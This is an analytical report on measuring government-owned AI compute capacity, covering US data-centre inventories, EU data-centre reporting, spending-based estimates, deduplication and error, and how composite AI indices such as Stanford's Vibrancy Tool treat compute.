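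In June 2019 OMB narrowed its definition of a data centre to purpose-built, physically separate spaces with their own backup power or cooling, and told agencies to stop reporting the rest. FedScoop reported that most of the excluded facilities were places like server rooms and closets. By August 2020 agencies had removed about 4,500 facilities from their inventories. They planned to keep running at least 842 of them, including 13 of more than 5,000 square feet.

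Between October 2019 and October 2021 the total number of data centres fell by 850. Agencies closed 67 in the first eleven months and planned to close 41 more by the end of September 2020. They closed 58 in the following year. That makes at most about 166 closures, if they kept to their plans, so around four-fifths of the fall must have had some other cause, presumably reclassification. The Treasury's count fell from 582 to 103, although it had reported only three closures in the first of those years.

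The numbers also do not fully add up. Subtracting 4,500 facilities from the August 2018 total of 5,916 leaves about 1,400, lower than both later totals. Agencies may have added sites in the meantime, or the figures may cover slightly different sets of facilities.

The definition mattered because OMB judged agencies on how many data centres they closed. MeriTalk's *GAO* reported that Gerry Connolly, a congressman who had helped write FITARA, objected that agencies should not be able to comply with the law by redefining a data centre. GAO worried about security, since every unlisted site could still give an attacker a way into government networks. It asked OMB to keep listing the smaller sites even if agencies no longer had to close them, but OMB did not.

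#### What the inventory measured

Even with a stable definition, the inventory would not have measured computing power, because it counted facilities. In October 2019 the Treasury had more than five times as many data centres as the Department of Energy, which had 107. But the Department of Energy owned Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and one hall with such a machine can hold more AI capacity than hundreds of server rooms.

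The inventory does not reliably show ownership, because the law covered data centres "owned, operated, or maintained by or on behalf of the agency", which is much broader than economic ownership. The housing department said it owned no data centres, yet GAO's table lists two for it. Someone counting owned machines would have to remove the sites that contractors own.

The Department of Defense had 638 of the 1,746 data centres in October 2021. A count that left out military computing, as the OECD's task force intended, would drop 37 percent of the American entries. The law allowed the department to report through a separate defence-wide plan.

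Counts of underused servers collected by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cannot be reliably compared across agencies. In 2009, OMB reported that some federal servers were in use only 5 percent of the time. From 2019, it let each agency set its own definition of an "underutilized" server and report how many it had, and no longer required agencies to report actual utilisation. The definitions varied widely. An agency that counts servers below 50 percent utilisation can look more wasteful than one that counts those below 10 percent, even if its servers are busier.

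GAO's auditors compared the agencies' inventories with OMB's public dashboard and the agencies' own plans, but did not visit the sites. They judged the data reliable enough for reporting on closures. A count of chips would need stricter checks, because an agency's plan and its inventory could both leave out the same machine.

#### Where it stands now

The programme's legal authority lapsed on 1 October 2022, and GAO says OMB no longer plans to update its guidance. The latest full count in GAO's reports is 1,746 data centres, from October 2021. Agencies planned to close 78 in fiscal year 2022, which would have left about 1,670 a year later if they closed all 78 and opened no new ones.

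Congress passed another law on federal data centres in December 2023, but it mainly concerns the reliability and security of new ones. By June 2021, before its authority lapsed, the old inventory had useful columns that recorded when an agency had marked a facility as mission-critical and what OMB had decided about it. An inventory of state compute could also keep exempt sites on the list and give the reason for each exemption.

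The American programme was backed by law, had quarterly reporting and an independent auditor, and ran for more than a decade. It still could not produce a consistent series, largely because the people who defined what counted as a data centre were also trying to reduce the number of data centres.

### The EU's data-centre reports

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires companies and public bodies to report every year on any data centre they own or operate whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due in September 2024.

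The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to include most large AI machines. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts before cooling by Pilz and colleagues' formula, so roughly 350 of them would reach it. A small university cluster would fall below the threshold unless it shared a building with other equipment, because the threshold applies to the whole data centre. Member states can set a lower one. Germany's 2023 law set it at 300 kilowatts, or about 210 H100s, so a count of German sites would not be comparable with one from a country that used the EU minimum.

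Operators report each site's name, location, owner, operator, floor area and installed power. They also report its use of energy, water and renewable electricity, its waste heat and its data traffic. The figure for server capacity comes from a test designed for ordinary servers, so it is of little use for AI chips. Estimating the number of chips from installed power requires knowing how much of that power goes to AI equipment.

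The directive exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. A weapons laboratory's computer would probably be exempt, but one that civilian researchers also used might not be. The figures can therefore omit flood-warning centres as well as military ones.

The Commission publishes only aggregate figures for each country and for the EU, such as the number of sites that reported, their combined installed power, their energy and water use, and their average efficiency. Its 2024 rules treat data on individual sites as confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish much of the same information, apart from business secrets, but a researcher would have to collect it from hundreds of websites.

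Only a minority of the expected sites seem to have reported in the first round. This affects comparisons between countries more than the missing detail does. Suppose two countries each have 300 megawatts of installed data centre power. If operators report 80 percent of it in one and 30 percent in the other, the published totals will be 240 and 90 megawatts, and the difference will reflect only how well each country enforced the reporting rule.

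The published data therefore do not identify state-owned sites, but the unpublished reports include each owner's name. A national authority could compare those names with the list of government bodies that its statistical office already keeps for the national accounts, and publish how many sites and megawatts belong to them. This would take little extra work and would not reveal any single site, except in countries where the state owns only one or two. The figures would still count buildings rather than the computers inside them, so government servers in a private company's data centre would appear under the company, and a supercomputer in a hall with other equipment would not appear separately.

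### Estimating from spending

National accounts already record what governments invest in computers, so another approach is to start with the money. Fonteneau and colleagues developed a method for the OECD and the European Commission that estimates AI investment in each EU country, public and private. They take total spending on an item from the national accounts and multiply it by an estimate of the share that goes to AI. For computer hardware the formula is:

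**AI hardware investment = total investment in computer hardware × (AI patents ÷ ICT patents)**

The reasoning is that the mix of products on the market should resemble the mix of recent inventions, and that buyers will buy them in about the same proportions. If there are a fifth as many patents for AI as for information and communication technology (ICT), a fifth of the spending on computers counts as AI spending under this method.

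AI investment in the EU in 2023 came to an estimated €257 billion, with a range from €220 billion to €294 billion. Skills, mostly the pay of ICT specialists, accounted for 41 percent and computer hardware for only 6 percent. Public-sector hardware made up 1.07 percent of the total, or about €2.75 billion.

The formula has odd effects at country level. The last column below is calculated by dividing the hardware estimate by the AI share.

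| Country | AI share applied | Estimated AI hardware investment, 2023 | Implied total hardware investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.331 | €2,569 million | About €7,800 million |
| Germany | 0.205 | €2,287 million | About €11,200 million |
| Finland | 0.087 | €51 million | About €580 million |
| Lithuania | 1.333 | €429 million | About €320 million |
| Slovenia | 0 | None | Cannot be calculated |

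In the estimates, Lithuania invested more in AI hardware than in all computer hardware, which is impossible. This can happen because AI patents are not a subset of ICT patents in the data. Four AI patents and three ICT patents would give Lithuania's ratio of 1.333, so one or two inventions may have decided the figure. Slovenia, Slovakia and Romania had no AI patents in the data and are therefore estimated to have no AI hardware investment, although Slovenia has a national supercomputing network. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that the patent shares strongly affect the results and call the zeros a potential drawback.

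Patents seem a particularly poor guide to what a government buys, because a ministry can order a thousand Nvidia chips even if its country invents no AI products.

Five countries, including Germany and Poland, had no separate data on public investment in computer hardware. Fonteneau and colleagues estimated Germany's from the split between public and private spending in Austria and Sweden. They define the public sector by activity, as public administration and defence, education, and health and social work, so it includes private schools and hospitals. Scientific research is a separate activity in the EU's classification, so a state research institute that runs a supercomputer would probably count as private.

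#### Why money does not convert into capacity

If the €2.75 billion were exactly right and had all been spent on H100s, at a hypothetical €50,000 each including a share of the servers and network, it would have bought 55,000 chips. That is more than the roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents that Pilz and colleagues found in the whole EU in March 2025, for all owners. Their dataset misses many machines, but the more likely explanation is that most of the money was spent on ordinary computers, since "computer hardware" in the national accounts includes laptops, desktops and storage.

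Timing adds another difficulty. Investment is a yearly flow, whereas capacity is what has accumulated and still works. To get from one to the other, a compiler would need to calculate:

**Capacity today = sum over past years of (money spent that year ÷ price of one unit of speed that year × share still running)**

The price term matters a lot because computing gets cheaper. If a euro buys a third more speed each year, €100 million spent in 2025 buys more than five times as much speed as the same sum in 2019. A government that spent early could therefore have spent more in total than another government and still have much less capacity. Calculating the last term requires data on retired machines, which few governments publish.

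The method also leaves out rented computing. When a ministry pays a cloud company by the hour, national accountants record the payment as a running cost, not as hardware investment. A government that moved its AI work from its own machines to a cloud would seem to cut its investment even if its researchers used just as many chips.

Figures from announcements are no better. Like the totals in the CNAS index, they mix money already spent with planned spending, according to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*. Differences in definition account for even larger gaps between estimates. An earlier estimate by the European Commission's research centre put EU investment in AI at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020. The €257 billion for 2023 is at least 16 times as much, and three years of growth cannot explain most of the difference.

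The 2025 revision of the national accounts will help only a little, because its new class, "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", records AI as software and leaves the chips in the general category of ICT equipment. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect AI investment to remain hard to value under the new rules, and name inputs that cross borders as one of the gaps. An example would be a government that trains models on chips rented abroad.

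Spending data are still useful for checking a list of machines. If the accounts show that a state spent €500 million on hardware for its research institutes but the list contains only €50 million worth of equipment, the list is probably missing at least one machine.

### Whether anyone has published an international count

As of December 2026, no international body appears to have published a count of government-owned compute. *AI Compute*, the OECD's page on its expert group, mentions the cloud data but no inventory of government-owned machines. The OECD plans to extend the cloud data to other "AI-relevant infrastructure", which could include public supercomputers, though it has not promised this.

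The OECD (2026) also released an index of national AI capabilities in February, which combines existing indicators from its policy observatory with new ones. A composite index can rank countries, but readers cannot work out a country's number of chips from its score. Older indices have the same weakness. For example, the Global AI Index, which the OECD's blueprint reviewed, built its infrastructure score from internet speeds, TOP500 data and exports of goods such as chips.

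Among unofficial sources, the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) benchmarks national compute capacity and describes the institute's 2023 edition as the first global exercise of its kind. It finds that Europe and North America, with 17 percent of the world's population, have 60 percent of installed servers, counting servers of every kind and owner. EuroHPC's online list of its own supercomputers is perhaps the closest thing to an official international register, but it covers only one owner.

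### What a usable questionnaire would ask

The simplest design would be one short form for each machine, which the operator fills in and a single national office checks. The operator knows the hardware, and the office can spot when two partners report the same system. The table lists the fields the form would need and the most likely reasons for blanks.

| Field | Why an agency might leave it blank |
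|---|---|
| Site, with a code that all agencies use | Fear of helping an attacker |
| Legal owner, economic owner and operator | The operator has not seen the contract |
| Level of government, and each partner's share | Each partner expects another to report it |
| Military or intelligence use | The law forbids an answer |
| Model and number of each type of chip | A company runs the service and does not tell the agency, or the owner fears export controls |
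| Dates of first use and retirement | The owner removed old servers gradually and kept no record |
| Test scores, with the number of chips tested | Nobody ran a test |
| Chip-hours available and used, and the AI share | The operator's software does not record which jobs are AI |
| Chips reserved from companies, with start and end dates | The contract buys a service or a budget, not chips |
| Purchase price, with running costs separate | The supplier gave a confidential discount or quoted one price for everything |

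The form should have separate codes for "none", "not known", "not applicable" and "refused". If a compiler treats every blank as zero, an agency that hides a large machine looks the same as one that owns nothing. Separate codes also help the compiler decide how to follow up, since an agency that does not know can have more time or a visit from a technician, while one that refuses may need a different rule about publication.

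It would help if surveys asked agencies for raw quantities and left the calculations to the national office. The American agencies had to decide for themselves what counted as an underused server. If each had reported the hours available and the hours used, OMB could have applied one threshold to all of them and changed it later without a new survey.

A survey can have a high response rate and still miss most of a country's capacity. If 19 of 20 agencies reply, the response rate is 95 percent, but if the missing agency owns 5,000 of the country's 8,000 AI chips, the survey covers only 37.5 percent of capacity. Before the survey begins, the office can use public sources such as the TOP500 to list the largest known machines, so that it can follow up with their owners first.

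A government that keeps its military chip count secret may have to withhold other figures too. If it publishes a total of 8,000 chips and a civilian count of 6,500, anyone can work out that the military has 1,500. Statistical offices face the same problem when one firm dominates an industry, and they respond by merging categories or withholding a second number to prevent the subtraction. A government could instead publish only the civilian total and state that it excludes defence. That seems the better choice for international comparison, because other countries could do the same.

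Even civilian figures could be sensitive in a small country. If a state owns only one AI machine, publishing the national total would disclose that machine's specification. Many research centres already publish such details, so the problem would mostly affect tax offices, police forces and health services. These agencies could report exact numbers in confidence, and the office could publish a range, such as 100 to 500 chips.

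Agencies would leave some questions blank because of how they expect others to use the answers. US federal agencies had reason to report fewer data centres because OMB was asking them to close some. An agency that hopes for a bigger budget might understate its capacity, and one that wants to look advanced might count chips it has ordered but not received. These incentives would be weaker if a statistical office with no say over budgets ran the survey, and an auditor could visit a few sites each year to count the chips.

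## Can the sources be combined into one national figure

A statistical office would have completed questionnaires from agencies, the country's TOP500 entries, Epoch AI's records and press releases. It can't simply add these up, because some machines may appear in several sources and others in none.

### From a pile of records to a total

The table follows five records for an invented country that has only ever bought H100 chips.

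| Record | Chips at face value | Chips that count |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 entry for the national computing centre, 50 petaFLOP/s, no chip count | About 1,280 | 0 (same machine as the next row) |
| Press release about the centre's new "AI factory" | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Machine shared with neighbouring countries, of which this one paid 30 percent | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| A state university's cluster | 400 | 400 |
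| A ministry's order, for delivery next year | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total | 9,880 | 3,100 |

The careless total is more than three times the careful one. To find the duplicate, the office has to estimate the number of chips from the TOP500 score. Microsoft's Eagle reached about 39 teraFLOP/s per H100, so a score of 50 petaFLOP/s suggests roughly 1,280 chips. That is close enough to 1,200 for the office to suspect that one machine is listed under two names, and a matching site and opening date would confirm it.

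The 1,500 chips for the shared machine should go on a separate line. They represent a right to computing time, and the country may not be the economic owner of any of them. But if all the partners use the same rule, their shares add up to 5,000 and the world total is correct.

The office then has to fill the gaps. It can estimate a missing speed from the chip model and count, or much more roughly from the machine's power draw or cost. The hardest case is an agency that never replied. Suppose the office has confirmed 3,100 chips, the police and the tax agency haven't replied, and similar agencies that did reply own between 0 and 300 chips each. The office could publish the confirmed total with a range of 3,100 to 3,700. Adding 150 chips for each missing agency without saying so would be worse, because readers couldn't tell the reported chips from the guesses.

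How far off a total is depends on where the errors come from. If an office adds up ten equally large machines and has each one's size wrong by about 20 percent, independently of the others, some of the errors cancel out and the total is typically off by about 6 percent (20 divided by the square root of ten). But if all ten use the same chip and the office has that chip's speed wrong by 20 percent, the total is also wrong by 20 percent. Missing machines are worse still, because they always make the total too low. This error can be very large, since Epoch AI estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

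These errors matter most when somebody ranks the results. Suppose two countries have estimated totals of 10 and 9 exaFLOP/s, each with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 24 percent chance that the second country is actually ahead. An office comparing many countries can draw a random value for each from its range, rank them, repeat this several thousand times and publish the span of places each country took. The data often support nothing more precise than "between fourth and ninth".

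### Four countries and five orders

Even perfect data would not settle the ranking. Imagine four countries whose governments each have one kind of computing power:

- Country A owns one system of 10,000 H100 chips.
- Country B owns ten systems of 1,000 H100 chips each.
- Country C owns nothing and rents 10,000 H100 chips from a company.
- Country D owns one machine with ordinary processors, which does 1 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits and 4 at 16 bits.

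An H100 has a theoretical speed of 67 teraFLOP/s at 64-bit precision and about 1 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit, so 10,000 of them total 0.67 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit and about 10 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit. The speeds in the table are in exaFLOP/s.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems owned | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | B, then A and D, then C |
| Owned total at 64 bits | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | D, then A and B, then C |
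| Owned total at 16 bits | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | A and B, then D, then C |
| Largest owned system at 16 bits | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A, then D, then B, then C |
| Total at 16 bits, including rented chips | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | A, B and C, then D |

Every country ranks first or joint first in at least one row. C ranks last in four rows and joint first in another, and D falls from first at 64 bits to last once rented chips are included. The 64-bit row is the closest to what the TOP500 reports, so a minister in D who wanted to train language models and looked only at that list would overestimate the country's position.

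A and B are level in three of the five rows, and they are the best illustration of the OECD's warning that ten machines do not equal one machine with their combined speed. Suppose a team needs 2.4 million chip-hours to train a model. On A's machine this takes 240 hours, or ten days. On any one of B's machines it takes 100 days. B's other nine can't help, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and B's sites have no fast network between them. (Some developers do train across several sites, but they connect them with very fast links.)

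If ten such teams arrive at once, B gives each team a machine and all ten finish on day 100. A runs the jobs one after another, so the first team finishes on day 10, the last on day 100, and the average finish is day 55. On paper, then, A can do anything B can at least as fast. It can also run jobs that are too large for any machine in B. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which gives A 800 terabytes in total and each machine in B 80 terabytes, so a simulation that needs 200 terabytes fits only on A.

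The advantage is smaller in practice, because big jobs lose speed to communication between chips. B also has strengths that none of the five rows measures. If the cooling fails at one site, B keeps 90 percent of its capacity and A loses everything. Ten universities with their own machines can probably train more students than one national centre with a queue. OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, a post about the task force's work, notes that even a data science laptop can be valuable for a student, though a laptop would barely change a national total.

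Ranking countries by number of machines can also mislead, because a country that replaced many inefficient servers with fewer AI-optimised ones would fall in the ranking while its capacity rose. The Tony Blair Institute found that Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada were leading this shift.

### Dividing by population, GDP or researchers

Large countries tend to have more computing capacity, so compilers often divide a country's total by some indicator of its size. The choice of divisor can change the ranking as much as the choice of measure can. The next table shows invented but plausible statistics for the three countries that own machines. C owns no capacity, so its figure is zero whatever the divisor.

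| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| GDP | $1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Researchers | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 16-bit exaFLOP/s per million people | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 16-bit exaFLOP/s per $1 trillion of GDP | 10 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s per 1,000 researchers | 50 | 100 | 80 |

D leads per head, A leads relative to GDP and B leads per researcher. GDP seems the right divisor for judging a government's effort, since it shows what the country could afford. The number of researchers suits questions about access, because researchers are the main users of most public machines, though many work in fields that need little computing. Population is mostly a stand-in for GDP or the number of researchers, except where the machines run services for the public.

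For some questions, capacity should not be divided by population or any other measure. For example, whether a country can train a model that needs 5,000 chips for a month depends on its largest machine, regardless of its population.

Dividing by population also magnifies the effect of decisions about how to credit shared machines. If Finland gets credit for all 380 petaFLOP/s of LUMI, it has about 68 petaFLOP/s per million people from that machine alone, compared with 17 if it gets credit for a quarter. The US Department of Energy's four largest machines come to about 13 per million Americans, so Finland's figure is either about five times the US figure or about a third higher. The choice of accounting rule would barely change the world total.

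### How existing indices treat compute

Several organisations publish a single score for each country's standing in AI. These scores are composite indexes, which convert different statistics to a common scale and average them. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares nine such projects and sorts them by whether they measure the supply of AI, the demand for it or both. Compute is one of many inputs to these scores.

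#### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 edition of this ranking, which scores 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". Two indicators measure compute: the number of supercomputers a country has on the TOP500 and their combined Rmax. They share the infrastructure pillar with exports of semiconductor parts and internet speed. The pillar accounts for 17.1 percent of the final score, and the two compute indicators account for about half of that, or 8.8 percent. Neither indicator separates government machines from company ones.

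The tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

**Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)**

It then takes a weighted average within each pillar and another across the pillars. Applying the two compute indicators to the invented countries, with theoretical 64-bit speed in place of Rmax, gives B 83 points, D 57, A 40 and C 0. B scores highest because its ten machines give it 100 out of 100 for the number of systems, while A, which has the same chips in one building, gets 10. D would overtake B only if the number of systems had less than 27 percent of the weight on compute, and Stanford gives it 47 percent.

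Four senior members of the team each scored the pillars and indicators for importance, and the tool uses the median scores to set the weights. Infrastructure got 6 out of 10. Fattorini and colleagues call it critical, but marked it down because they lacked figures on things such as data centres. Its 8.8 percent weight therefore reflects the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. That is sensible in a ranking, but it means the weight is not an estimate of how much compute matters.

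The tool replaces missing values with the median of all the countries for that year. If an indicator is missing for every country, the tool drops it and redistributes its weight. Using the median is common and does little harm for something like internet speed, where most countries are fairly close together, but it could do a lot of harm for compute. Suppose C owns no compute, but its value is missing from the data. D owns 4 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits and the other two countries own 10 each, so the median is 10 and C ties for first place. D's score falls from 40 out of 100 to zero, because D now has the lowest value instead of C.

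Gaps in the TOP500 can lower a score like this. China went from 227 listed systems in 2019 to 18 in November 2026, which cuts its score on that indicator from 100 points to 11 if the lowest country has no listed systems. At the 2024 weights, that takes 3.7 points off its overall score.

A few points can change a country's rank because most countries score close together. In the 2023 ranking, only 9 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can greatly change the ranks of countries in the middle or lower tiers. The United Arab Emirates was fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. France could have closed that gap with extra Rmax equal to about 4 percent of the difference in Rmax between the lowest country and the highest. Users can set their own weights with sliders to see how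 easily a country's rank changes.

The latest edition came out in November 2025, with data extended to 2024 and fewer indicators (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). India rose from fourth place to third, as NDTV reported in *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025). But its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59, the figure LatestLY gives for the new edition. India moved up because the United Kingdom, which had scored 27.21, fell further. Since the list of indicators changed and every score depends on the best country's result, neither the rise in rank nor the fall in score shows whether India's AI sector grew. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026.

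#### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD published its own composite, which measures how far member countries have carried out its 2019 recommendation on AI. It has 28 indicators across five policy areas: research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, governance, skills and international co-operation (OECD, 2026). Compute fits most naturally under the AI ecosystem, where the recommendation deals with infrastructure.

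The OECD's count of commercial cloud regions is the most likely source for a compute indicator. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote that their work would contribute data to the index, which was then in preparation. A score built on that count would credit C's 10,000 rented chips to the landlord's country and would miss everything that A, B and D own. The index probably has no indicator for state-owned machines, because the OECD has no published inventory of them.

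The technical paper sets rules for filling in missing values, putting the indicators on one scale, and weighting and adding them. If all 28 indicators counted equally, each would carry 3.6 percent of the score, so two compute indicators together would carry less than the 8.8 percent in Stanford's tool. The cloud data also don't include the number of chips in each place, though the OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity.

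The OECD states that the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and that indicators may change from one year to the next. Economists therefore can't assume that a higher score reflects government action, because a country's score could also rise when the OECD replaces an indicator.

#### The State of Compute Access

The Tony Blair Institute's benchmark is the only one of the three that is entirely about compute. The 2024 edition covers 67 countries, 12 more than the first, and relies partly on data from the research firm Omdia. Its inputs go well beyond machines. The institute dropped seven indicators that either moved closely with others or were not strong drivers of compute, and added four: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, availability of clean energy, and energy independence. A country could therefore improve its standing by building wind farms, which may well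 help it host data centres later but would add no computing power now.

The institute sets out its full method in a separate annex. In the main report, it deals with China's secrecy by leaving the country out of some comparisons. For example, it says the United States announced 5,796 megawatts of new data centres for the following three years, more than the known total for every other country in the set except China. Leaving a country out is more honest than giving it the median, but a reader who misses the exclusion will think the United States has a larger lead than the evidence shows.

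Growth rates can also distort an index of this kind. The institute reports that data-centre floor space in Israel increased by 20,000 percent, which is possible only from a very small recorded base. A country that started with more could have added the same floor space and scored far lower. The benchmark also counts servers regardless of who owns them, so it can't isolate a government's own share.

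### The case for one number

A minister who has a few minutes to defend a budget can use "we have a third of what our neighbour has" more easily than a table with footnotes. Agreeing on a single figure also makes it harder for a government to hide a poor result. In the four-country example, all four ministers could truthfully say that their country comes first. If the countries had agreed beforehand to compare the 16-bit total of owned machines, C's minister would have to explain why C's total is zero.

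Economists have a different reason. Perset hoped to look for links between compute and income per head, but there are only 38 OECD members to compare. With so few countries, a statistical test can't separate the effects of five measures that mostly rise and fall together. A single measure, chosen before anyone looks at the results, gives a clearer test, even if it contains some error. If the errors are random and have a quarter of the variance of the true figures, the estimated effect is about 80 percent of its real size, which is tolerable. Errors that depend on the country, such as those caused by China's secrecy, can distort the result much more.

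GDP can add up things as different as haircuts and steel because their prices roughly measure how much one is worth relative to the other. Rental prices could in principle do the same for chips, and they would reflect memory and networking because customers pay more for them. But nobody rents out LineShine's processors on an open market. Rental prices also fall as newer chips arrive, so unless whoever compiled the figure held prices fixed, a country's total would shrink from year to year even if it switched nothing off.

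A composite index is a poor substitute for a single national figure. Stanford's overall score, for example, includes publications, citations and patents, so an economist who used it to test whether better infrastructure leads to more AI research would find a link even if there were none.

### The case for a small table

Ownership, access and scale measure different things. The owned total shows what the state could keep using if a supplier withdrew. The total with rented chips shows what researchers can get this year, and the largest system shows what one team could attempt. C is strong on the second measure and has nothing on the other two. Merging the three would require deciding how many rented chips count as one owned chip, which depends on how likely a government thinks the supplier is to withdraw.

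The OECD's framework supports the same conclusion. In its 2023 blueprint, the OECD asks governments to plan for capacity (availability and use), effectiveness (people and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). B does better than A on part of resilience and worse on part of capacity. The OECD also warned that its cloud results are not a definitive measure of success, because one country may choose to build its own supercomputers while another secures computing power abroad through regional partnerships.

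The small table seems the better choice, mainly because adding up within a row needs only a conversion between chips, while combining rows needs a political judgement that the compiler shouldn't make. Four or five rows would be enough. The arguments for a single number still apply to how people use the table, so the compiler should name one row as the headline before the data come in, to stop ministers choosing it afterwards. Economists should also say in advance which row they mean to test. For a count of government-owned compute, the natural headline is the owned total at 16 bits, with the largest system next to it. D could fairly object that it bought its machine for science, but the 64-bit row covers that use.

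### Announcements and idle machines

Governments respond to rankings, whether these rest on a single number or a table, and the easiest way to rise may be to announce a machine or buy one that nobody uses. The Tony Blair Institute's indicator for data-centre investment counts announced megawatts, so a plan that later collapses helps a country as much as one that goes ahead. The American inventory of federal data centres shrank mostly through reclassification, which shows how easily a target can distort a count.

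Counting only machines in use on a fixed date keeps announced machines that are not yet running out of the total. Listing planned machines in a separate column lets readers compare last year's plans with this year's results.

Idle machines are harder to account for. If A's chips are busy 40 percent of the time and B's 90 percent, A delivers about 35 million chip-hours a year and B about 79 million, although both have the same total. But a government may have good reason to keep some chips free for emergencies. Power cuts can also force chips to sit idle. The Tony Blair Institute reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan African countries, compared with one in North America, so the same chips would do less work in sub-Saharan Africa.

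Publishing the hours used as well as the capacity answers most of the objection, but hours can also mislead. A centre that expects to be judged on them can fill its machine with pointless jobs, or leave old programs inefficient because slow code uses more hours. Counting only the hours of users who had to describe their project and apply for time would make this harder. It would not stop a government from trying to raise its ranking by buying the chips with the most theoretical FLOP/s per euro, whatever their memory or software. Publishing an MLPerf training time beside the capacity would expose such a machine.
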